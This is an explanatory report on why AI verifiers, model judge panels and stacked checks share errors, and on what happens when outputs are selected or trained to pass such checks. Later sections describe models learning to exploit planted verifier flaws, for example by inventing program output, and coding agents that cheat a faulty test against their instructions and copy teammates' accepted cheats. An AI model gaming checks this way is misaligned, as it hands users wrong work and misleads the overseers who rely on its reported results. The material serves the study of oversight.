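| Tan and colleagues, 9.6% | Llama 3.1 70B consistently makes the same error | Questions on which Qwen2.5 14B makes a self-consistent error | Short answers in the model's own words |

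One pair of models could produce all three percentages. Suppose model A gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and model B gets 160 wrong. Both are wrong on 60 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 36 of those. Model A repeats 100 of its 200 errors every time it is asked, and model B consistently makes the same error on 10 of those 100.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, out of questions that both get wrong | 36 of 60 (60%) |
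| Both wrong, out of questions that at least one gets wrong | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Same self-consistent error, out of A's self-consistent errors | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Same wrong answer, out of all A's errors | 36 of 200 (18%) |

How often two models make the same mistake also depends on how many wrong answers the task allows. When both get a four-option question wrong, they will often pick the same answer because there are only three wrong ones. When models answer in their own words, they can be wrong in many more ways. A yes-or-no verdict can be wrong in only one way, so two verifiers that are both wrong about an item always agree.

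The 18% is the most useful of these figures for someone who wants model B to check model A. It would be B's false acceptance rate if B answered every question without seeing A's answer and a program then compared the two. But people usually show B the answer and ask whether it is right, and B may then accept a convincing mistake that it would not have made alone. The false acceptance rate can therefore be much higher than the overlap suggests, as it was for the verifier that accepted 83% of Qwen3 32B's wrong answers.

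## How much do extra verifiers add when they make the same mistakes?

If one verifier accepts 30% of wrong outputs, the obvious remedy is to add more. The system can then accept an output if most verifiers accept it, or only if all of them do.

Both arrangements work very well if the verifiers err independently, meaning that one verifier's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Condorcet showed in 1785 that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of 25 about 98%. Gates remove errors even faster. If each gate accepts 30% of wrong outputs, three independent gates together accept 2.7% ($0.3^3$), and ten accept about six in a million.

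Models learn from much of the same text and share many of their errors, so these figures are too optimistic.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers had the same hope decades ago. In N-version programming, several people write separate programs from one specification, and the computer uses the majority output. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs helped control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg.

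In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

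Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made the same mistakes in the same hard parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Using students from two universities did not help, since every shared fault in the first analysis appeared at both. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would do little to prevent such failures.

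The experiment used small programs for a single problem, and supporters of N-version programming criticised it. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why this should happen. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on input $x$. If we pick two programs at random, the chance that both fail on a random input is the average of $\theta^2$, which equals

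$$(\text{average of } \theta)^2 + \text{variance of } \theta$$

The first term is the chance that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, but 20% of programs fail on any given input in the other 1%. The average program then fails on 0.2% of inputs, so independence predicts that two programs will fail together on 4 inputs in a million. They actually fail together on 400 in a million (1% × 20% × 20%). Differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to cause this, even if the programmers never copied from each other or studied together.

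In an example by Eckhardt and Lee with made-up but plausible input difficulties, five programs voting together failed about 100 times less often than one program. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed more than 100,000 times less often. Eckhardt and Lee also showed that extra programs can do harm, because a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on an input that most programmers would get wrong.

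### The same test with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It used the original specification, three programming languages and 23 models from several companies (including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4). Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million new tests, whereas 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

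Voting still reduced failures, from 387 tests for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 (68%) never failed, so the rest must have failed on about 416 tests on average, slightly more than the average single program. Voting seems to have prevented nearly all failures when at most one program in the group had a serious fault, but very few when two had the same one.

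### How many votes a panel is worth

A formula from survey statistics measures how much correlated votes are worth. If we average $k$ independent judgments, the variance of the average, a measure of its random error, is $1/k$ of the variance of one judgment. If the judgments have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ with one another, the variance shrinks less, by the factor that a smaller number of independent judgments would give. That number is the effective number of votes:

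$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

When $\bar\phi$ is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes. When it is 1, they always err together and are worth one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models, which gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

| Judges, with an average correlation of 0.391 | Effective votes |
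|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

The effective number of judges never exceeds $1/\bar\phi$, which is 2.56 here, however many we add. The formula describes how far averaging reduces random error, so two independent models would not necessarily match the panel's accuracy.

Kohli's judges came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

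Kohli predicted the accuracy of an independent panel by simulating judges with the same error patterns as the real ones but drawing each vote separately. The simulation also accounted for some pairs being harder than others, based on how much the human annotators had disagreed. Kohli ran the same comparison on three other sets of questions.

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Independent panel (predicted) | Effective votes |
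|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| More plausible of two explanations (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Better of two replies (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On the first task, the panel was 22 points less accurate than independent judges would have been. On the other three tasks, it did worse than its best member. Comparing it with its best member is a little unfair, because a user can't know which judge is best without an answer key.

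Even unanimous verdicts were wrong fairly often. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of these. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on about 99.98%. Unanimity is still a useful signal, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the pairs where any judge dissented. The pattern was the same in *ReviewMap* (2026), where three models classified 470 comments from peer reviews. Their verdict matched the most common human label 94.7% of the time when all three agreed, and 57.5% of the time when they did not.

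### Can better weighting recover the lost votes?

Kohli tested three alternatives to a majority vote, which counts every judge equally. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's score on the first task from 72.0% to 72.2%. A second method, which estimates each judge's error rates without an answer key, lowered it to 70.7%. Across all four tasks, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction. A third method, which accounted for correlations between the judges' errors, closed 21% of the gap on one task but did worse than a majority vote on another.

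Weighting the judges' votes cannot help much when the judges share an error. If all nine choose the same wrong label, any set of positive weights will produce that label.

Errors were only slightly less correlated between judges from different companies (0.389 on average) than between judges from the same company (0.44). The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94.

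Some of the shared errors in the sentence tasks may not be real errors, because the correct label is whatever most annotators chose, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which they disagreed. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", so the models may apply that label more broadly than the annotators did. Labeling differences cannot explain the whole result, though. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes, and RewardBench, which has fixed answers, gave the lowest figure of all.

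These are also classification tasks with two or three possible answers, and most of the judges are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the figures may differ for other tasks and newer models.

### Later gates face harder errors

Later gates also lose much of their value because the errors that pass the first gate are harder to catch. For example, 1,000 wrong outputs might include 200 subtle errors, each with a 90% chance of passing any given gate, and 800 obvious ones, each with a 15% chance. The first gate would accept about 180 subtle errors and 120 obvious ones, or 30% of the total. Subtle errors would then make up 60% of the errors reaching the second gate, up from 20% at the first.

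| Gate | Wrong outputs that reach it | Wrong outputs it accepts | False acceptance rate at this gate | Accepted if all errors were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 300 |
| Second | 300 | 180 | 60% | 90 |
| Third | 180 | 149 | 83% | 27 |

The verifier has not become worse. The earlier gates removed the errors that it is good at catching.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turned this into a general theory. Let $p_0$ be the share of outputs that are correct before any check, and assume for now that the gates never reject a correct output. Each wrong output has its own probability $\alpha$ of getting past a gate, so it gets past $k$ gates with probability $\alpha^k$. Let $m_k$ be the average of $\alpha^k$ over all the wrong outputs. After $k$ gates, the correct outputs still make up $p_0$ of the original total, and the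 surviving wrong ones make up $(1-p_0)\,m_k$. The share of accepted outputs that are correct, which Han calls reliability, is therefore

$$r_k = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,m_k}$$

If every error is equally hard to catch, $m_k$ is the false acceptance rate raised to the power $k$. If some errors are harder to catch than others, $m_k$ is larger than this from the second gate on.

Han measures the difference by the correlation $\rho$ between two gates' verdicts on the same wrong output. With an average false acceptance rate of $\bar\alpha$, the share of errors that get past two gates is

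$$m_2 = \bar\alpha^2 + \rho\,\bar\alpha(1-\bar\alpha)$$

In Han's main example, $\bar\alpha$ and $\rho$ are both 0.3. Two gates then accept $0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.21 = 15.3\%$ of wrong outputs, instead of the 9% they would accept if their errors were uncorrelated. Half of the outputs are correct before checking, so the reliability is $1/1.153$, or 86.7%, instead of $1/1.09$, or 91.7%.

For more than two gates, we need to know how $\alpha$ varies from one error to another. Han assumes it follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1.

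| Gates | Reliability if independent | Reliability with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The correlation makes no difference with one gate, but with ten, a developer who assumed independence would expect about 6 wrong outputs per million accepted and would get about 18,000. The tenth gate accepts 86% of the wrong outputs that reach it.

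### Errors that no gate can see

In Han's example, reliability keeps creeping towards 100%, because every error has at least a small chance of being caught. That is no longer true if the verifier has a complete blind spot, a kind of error that it accepts every time. If these invisible errors are a share $s$ of all wrong outputs, $m_k$ can never fall below $s$. With $w$ as the share of outputs that are wrong at the start, the share of wrong outputs among those accepted can never fall below

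$$\frac{ws}{(1-w) + ws}$$

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 outputs, 1,000 of them wrong, and every verifier misses the same 100 errors. Even if the verifiers catch the other 900 errors and accept every correct output, 100 of the 9,100 accepted outputs (1.1%) are wrong. Adding more verifiers that miss the same errors would not lower this rate, but adding a different one that caught 50 of the 100 would cut it to about 0.55%.

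Extra gates can make things worse, because real verifiers also reject correct outputs. Suppose each gate catches 70% of the visible errors that reach it and rejects 5% of the correct outputs.

| Gates | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 8,550 | 370 | 4.1% |
| 2 | 8,123 | 181 | 2.2% |
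| 4 | 7,331 | 107 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 5,389 | 100 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 3,226 | 100 | 3.0% |

After about four gates, nearly all the visible errors are gone. Each further gate removes correct outputs but none of the 100 invisible errors, so the share of wrong outputs rises again.

This can happen without a complete blind spot. In Han's example, the verifier accepts an average of 67% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. Reliability peaks at 78.7% with five gates and falls to 62.3% with twenty, because few correct outputs are certain to pass, while some wrong ones almost always pass.

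The theory makes the strong simplifying assumption that a given output has the same chance of passing at every gate, and that nothing else links the gates' verdicts. This fits when a developer asks one model for a verdict several times at a temperature above zero. If the verdict never changes between runs, as with a fixed program, a second run adds nothing. The assumption fits verifiers from different companies poorly, because one may easily catch an error that another cannot detect.

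Han tested the theory only on simulated data that followed its assumptions, so the tests show that the method can recover a correlation when the theory is true, but not that real verifiers behave this way. The correlation of 0.3 is also just an illustration, so the 98.2% is not a forecast for a real system.

A developer can test the theory on real verifiers by collecting the generator's own wrong outputs and asking the verifier about each one at least twice. Two verdicts per output are enough to estimate the correlation, but blind spots are much harder to measure. Han simulated two cases, one in which a tenth of the errors got past each gate 100% of the time and one in which they did so 97% of the time. Adding gates can never raise reliability above 91% in the first case, but eventually brings it close to 100% in the second. The two cases looked almost the same with five verdicts per error,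 and Han needed 50 to tell them apart clearly.

### Are people any more independent?

It isn't obvious that adding a human reviewer to the series would work better than adding another AI model. People wrote the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and some of those programs failed on the same inputs.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, answers that this objection compares the wrong pair. The question is whether the reviewer tends to miss the errors that this particular generator makes. Whether reviewers share errors with one another is a separate matter. Let $b(x)$ be the chance that the generator makes an error on task $x$, and $t(x)$ the chance that the reviewer misses it. The share of all tasks on which an error gets through is

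$$(\text{average of } b) \times (\text{average of } t) + \text{covariance of } b \text{ and } t$$

The covariance is positive when the reviewer tends to miss a larger share of errors on the tasks where the generator errs more often. In a simple example, half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The generator errs on 2% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hard ones, and the reviewer misses 10% of errors on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones. Multiplying the averages (10% and 30%) gives 3%, but errors actually get through on 4.6% of tasks.

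Ghanem argues that this covariance should be smaller for a person than for a second model, because people and models learn in different ways from different material. In image classification, for example, tiny changes to a picture that are designed to fool one classifier often fool others completely, but affect people only slightly, and only when they have very little time to look. This suggests that people and models make different mistakes, but such pictures are deliberate attacks and so are weak evidence about ordinary mistakes. Language models also learn from what people write, so a model may well have the same common misconceptions as its reviewer. Ghanem reports no new experiment and accepts that someone has to measure how independent a given person is from a given model.

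The proposed measurement divides the share of the generator's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share it misses of errors planted by someone else. If those shares are 45% and 30%, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests shared blind spots, but it could also mean that planted errors are easier to find. It would be safer to give a human reviewer and a model reviewer the same two sets of errors and compare their ratios.

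Kohli makes a rough comparison between the nine models and panels of ten people on the sentence tasks and AlphaNLI. The panels were worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the models. But the comparison favours people, because the correct answer was defined as what most of the same annotators had said.

A comparison of AI and human reviewers of scientific papers has the same weakness. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports on a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues in which eight models from different companies reviewed 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Together, the models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. Even combined, the eight reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers found.

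Nine models then acted as adjudicators, deciding from the reviews whether to accept each paper. After reading AI reviews, all nine voted to accept one paper that the conference had rejected, but most voted to reject it when they read the human reviews instead. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones. The conference's decisions are not ground truth, and some of this difference was to be expected because conferences normally base their decisions on the human reviews. Still, the result shows that nine adjudicators can agree because they all read the same reviews.

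People can lose their independence in the same way. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to think it was secure. A reviewer who reads the model's verdict first may adopt its assumptions, so Ghanem recommends that people record their own judgment before seeing the verdict. The same precaution makes sense for models, because when the eight AI reviewers read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but agreed no better with the human ratings.

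## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to pass the check?

Most of the error rates so far describe outputs that a model produced without regard to the verifier. But developers often have a model try again until an answer passes, or train it on the answers that pass. Both methods favour whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers it fails to catch, so an error that is rare among single outputs can become common among the outputs people receive.

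### Trying again until an answer passes

Suppose a model gets a programming problem right in 20% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Of 100 attempts, 20 are correct and pass, but so do 8 of the 80 wrong ones. Only 20 of the 28 accepted answers (71%) are correct. This is Han's reliability formula for a single gate, with $p$ as the share of attempts that are correct and $f$ as the false acceptance rate:

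$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

Every attempt has the same odds, so the first one to pass has a 71% chance of being correct, however many attempts came before it. Retrying only makes it more likely that some attempt passes.

| Attempts allowed | User gets a correct answer | User gets a wrong answer | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| 3 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 10 | 69% | 28% | 4% |
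| No limit | 71% | 29% | 0% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* and tested it on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test suites as the ground truth. Some weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. The limit disappears only if $f$ is zero, as with a proof checker and a correctly stated theorem.

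Retrying can also make accepted answers less reliable across a set of problems. Suppose half the problems are easy, with 80% of attempts correct, half are hard, with 1% correct, and $f$ is still 10%. With one attempt per problem, most accepted answers are to easy problems, and 13% of all accepted answers are wrong. With unlimited attempts, the hard problems also get accepted answers, nearly all of them wrong, and the overall share of wrong answers rises to 47%.

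Stroebl and colleagues saw a steep rise of this kind with Llama 3.1 70B and a much slower one with the Code Llama models. They also calculated that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation is free. If the harm is great enough, it is best to make no attempts.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) extended the formula to several generators and to verifiers whose mistakes are correlated. Across 17 models, the false acceptance rate of HumanEval's tests (the share of wrong programs that pass) rose with the generator's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that a weaker model's accepted programs are more often wrong. Both results can hold because a stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs, even though more of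 them pass. For example, if a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, those two rates imply that 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

Some verifiers give a score instead of a pass or fail, so developers can adjust the cut-off for a stronger generator. Iyengar tested 19 such verifiers on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. At a fixed cut-off, 16 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. After Iyengar reset the cut-offs so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 still accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce. Unit tests have no cut-off to adjust, so a developer who switches to a better generator may need to write better tests.

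### Random errors mostly slow training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards typically compares several answers to the same problem, each with a reward of 1 or 0, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Gupta and Joshi give a formula for how verifier errors weaken this signal. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $b$ be the false rejection rate. If the errors are random, the average reward is

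$$f + J r^*, \qquad \text{where } J = 1 - f - b$$

Correct and wrong answers both earn an average reward of at least $f$, the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, so $f$ cancels out when training compares answers with one another. This leaves $J$, the difference in average reward between a correct answer and a wrong one. A verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones has a $J$ of 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, so its signal is weaker than a perfect verifier's but still favours correct answers.

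In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculated that over a long training run, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero if $J$ is positive. If $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, the model gets steadily worse. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with artificial errors in the rewards. Its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative.

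Models can learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives a $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with the rewards reversed on 30% of questions, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Slower learning also means a worse model if the developer runs out of money or time. The model that Rad and colleagues trained with a $J$ of 0.3 scored about 15 or 16, compared with 20.8 without errors.

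### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

If a verifier systematically accepts wrong answers that have some feature, a model gets more reward by producing that feature more often. Random errors don't train the model toward any particular kind of wrong answer, because nothing about a wrong answer predicts whether the verifier will accept it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in a verifier for sums with decimals, then used the verifier to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B.

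| Planted error | What the model learned | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | To start with "Certainly" and then mostly reason correctly | Levels off early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | To write code and invent its output | Falls almost to zero |
| Accepts any answer close enough to the right one | To give approximate answers | Levels off early |
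| Rejects correct answers in English | To answer in Chinese (Qwen) or confuse the language detector (OLMo) | Rises late |

Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The effects differed because "Certainly" usually introduced ordinary working, while "python" came with imaginary program runs that gave wrong results.

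The false acceptance rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. In one test, Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low with one that accepted such errors in only one direction. The second verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at first but produced a worse model, apparently because it pushed every answer the same way.

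Using a correct verifier in one training step out of ten was enough to prevent most of the early levelling off. Preventing the "python" collapse required a correct verifier in every second step, and in most cases the models kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

These errors were planted in a simple task, and real verifiers' errors may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with the original MBPP tests, which accept some faulty programs. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but training did not make such programs more common. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on new problems.

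Other real verifiers have failed badly. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also describe, a model learned that its judge approved answers consisting only of a stock opening, and 94% of its outputs became just "Thought Process:". Training can reinforce an output that fools the verifier only if the model happens to produce it, so the same verifier may be adequate for one model and not for another.

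### A dashboard that cannot see the errors

Companies can save money by having a cheap model answer every question and a stronger one check the answers and replace those it rejects. They can then train the cheap model on the replacements, hoping it will need fewer corrections. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested this on school arithmetic problems, hiding the answer key from the verifier.

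With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the false acceptance rate rose from 12% for a Qwen2.5 generator with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion. There was no clear difference between the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger generators make more convincing mistakes.

The researchers then put the 7-billion-parameter model through several rounds of training. A dashboard based on the verifier's verdicts showed an error rate of about 3% throughout, while the true share of wrong answers reaching users ranged from 14% to 32%. The dashboard counted an answer as wrong only if the verifier rejected it, so it missed every mistake the verifier accepted.

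Training on the replacements made the model worse, while an untrained copy stayed near 13%, so the rise to 32% does not show that the model learned to fool its verifier. This was also a single training run with a small model, and another run might go differently. But even the smallest gap, 3% against 14%, is large, and its cause does not depend on how the training went.

A stronger verifier reduced the problem but also rejected some correct answers. On harder mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of the 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, compared with 42% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, though only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. Rajput and colleagues conclude that replacing the rejected answers cancels the savings. Most of those replacements were needed because of the generator's errors, however, since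 even a perfect verifier would have rejected 39% of the answers.

Even training that improves the model could leave many errors, because the model is corrected only for mistakes the verifier catches. In a simulation where training improved the model, the share of wrong answers reaching users fell from 33% to 25% and stayed there, while the dashboard showed about 5%. Rajput and colleagues recommend regularly checking a small sample of answers against the ground truth. Even 100 randomly chosen answers would probably have exposed the gap in their experiment, since they would contain at least 14 errors on average, while the dashboard implied 3.

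### Training a model to agree with itself

If developers train a model to approve its own answers, its approval may stop being evidence that the answers are correct, though early results were encouraging. In 2023, ChatGPT would correctly answer 15 when asked for 7 + 8, then respond "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, tried to reduce such contradictions through training. They had Alpaca-30B, an early open model, answer questions and judge its answers, then trained it only on the cases where its answer and judgment agreed. They repeated this for three rounds without checking any answers against known correct ones.

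| Training round | Answers and judgments agree | Average score for answers | Accuracy of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 64% | 80% |
| 1 | 86% | 76% | 87% |
| 2 | 93% | 77% | 88% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% | 88% |

(These are averages over six tasks, including arithmetic, trivia and rewriting text in a given style.)

The first round helped because answers on which the model agreed with itself were more likely to be correct. On arithmetic, 83% of those answers were correct, compared with 66% of all answers. Later rounds increased agreement but improved accuracy little. On a task of changing one number in an equation to reach a new total, the score for answers fell from 62.5% to 47.5% in the third round, while agreement stayed at 97%.

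A model that agrees with nearly all of its own answers is a poor check on them. If it approves 94% of its answers, it rejects only 6%. If 26% of its answers are wrong, then even if every answer it rejects is wrong, it still accepts 20 of every 26 wrong answers, so its false acceptance rate is at least 77%. This is only an illustration, because Li and colleagues deliberately asked for wrong answers in some of their tests, so their agreement figures are not approval rates.

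More recent methods reward a model for giving the most common answer among its own attempts at a problem. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%, although the model may have seen the problems in its original training. At the start of such training, the most common answer was correct only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This is because when the most common answer was wrong, most attempts that gave a different answer were also wrong, so they correctly received zero reward.

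This advantage disappears once the attempts converge on the same wrong answer. In longer training on larger sets of problems, every reward based only on the model's own outputs or confidence eventually led to collapse, typically by about 1,000 steps. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In another, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

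A little outside information can prevent this collapse. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correct answers to 20% of the problems stopped it if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. In another, requiring a Lean proof of the majority answer worked about as well as training with an answer key.

### When other agents see an accepted cheat

A verifier's mistakes can also spread without training if models work together and can see which submissions have passed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on this. Agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code to satisfy it, which their instructions forbade.

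Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. When working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated without seeing an example, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record and were not given that sentence.

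Cheats spread even when an AI reviewer caught them. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a false acceptance rate of 0.6%, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as both permission and a demonstration of how to pass. The label mattered, since adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But even a rejected cheat shows other agents code that passes the faulty test.

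The effect varied greatly between models. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6-terra and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid tested only programming tasks with one faulty test and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often such cheating starts in ordinary use.

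Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within one conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

In networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' work but no verdicts, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of other agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% if honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings did much less once the record labelled a cheat as accepted. In the team experiments, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the cheat had that label, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

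## What does a passed check show about safety?

Vaid's cheating agents wrote code that passed its tests, so the test results alone could not reveal the cheating. Developers still use automated checks for safety, with good reason.

One reason to use a model verifier is that it can check every answer. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day, and 100 of them would help someone do harm. Reviewers who read a random 1% of the answers and never make a mistake will find about one of the 100. A model verifier that reads every answer and accepts 30% of the harmful ones will stop 70 before they reach a user, using one model run per answer.

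Automated checks may also help where people cannot judge. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who can't tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Researchers working on "scalable oversight" try to reduce such problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably, for example by giving the judges an AI assistant.

A check that can only reject outputs cannot add harmful ones. So even a poor check reduces the number of harmful outputs, as long as nobody relaxes the other safeguards because of it.

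How much a pass shows depends on the verifier's false acceptance rate $a$ (here for unsafe outputs) and its false rejection rate $b$ (for safe ones). A pass multiplies the odds that an output is safe by

$$\frac{1-b}{a}$$

A verifier that accepts 30% of unsafe outputs and rejects 5% of safe ones is about three times as likely to pass a safe output as an unsafe one, so a pass roughly triples the odds that the output is safe. If a verifier accepts safe and unsafe outputs equally often, a pass leaves those odds unchanged.

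### Models as judges of harm

Developers usually have a model decide whether an output is safe, because there is no set of correct answers to check against. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a study from March 2026, compared such safety judges with people. The researchers tried to get four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to comply with 100 harmful requests. People then rated 6,642 of the replies that one judge had classed as harmful. They used a five-point scale from refusal to full compliance, and the top three levels counted as harmful.

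By that standard, only 1,437 of the flagged replies (22%) were harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) then tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, on flagged replies. The paper gives their average accuracy as 53% in one place and 57% in another, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If a judge is right 55% of the time on both safe and harmful replies, a pass multiplies the odds that a reply is safe by only about 1.2.

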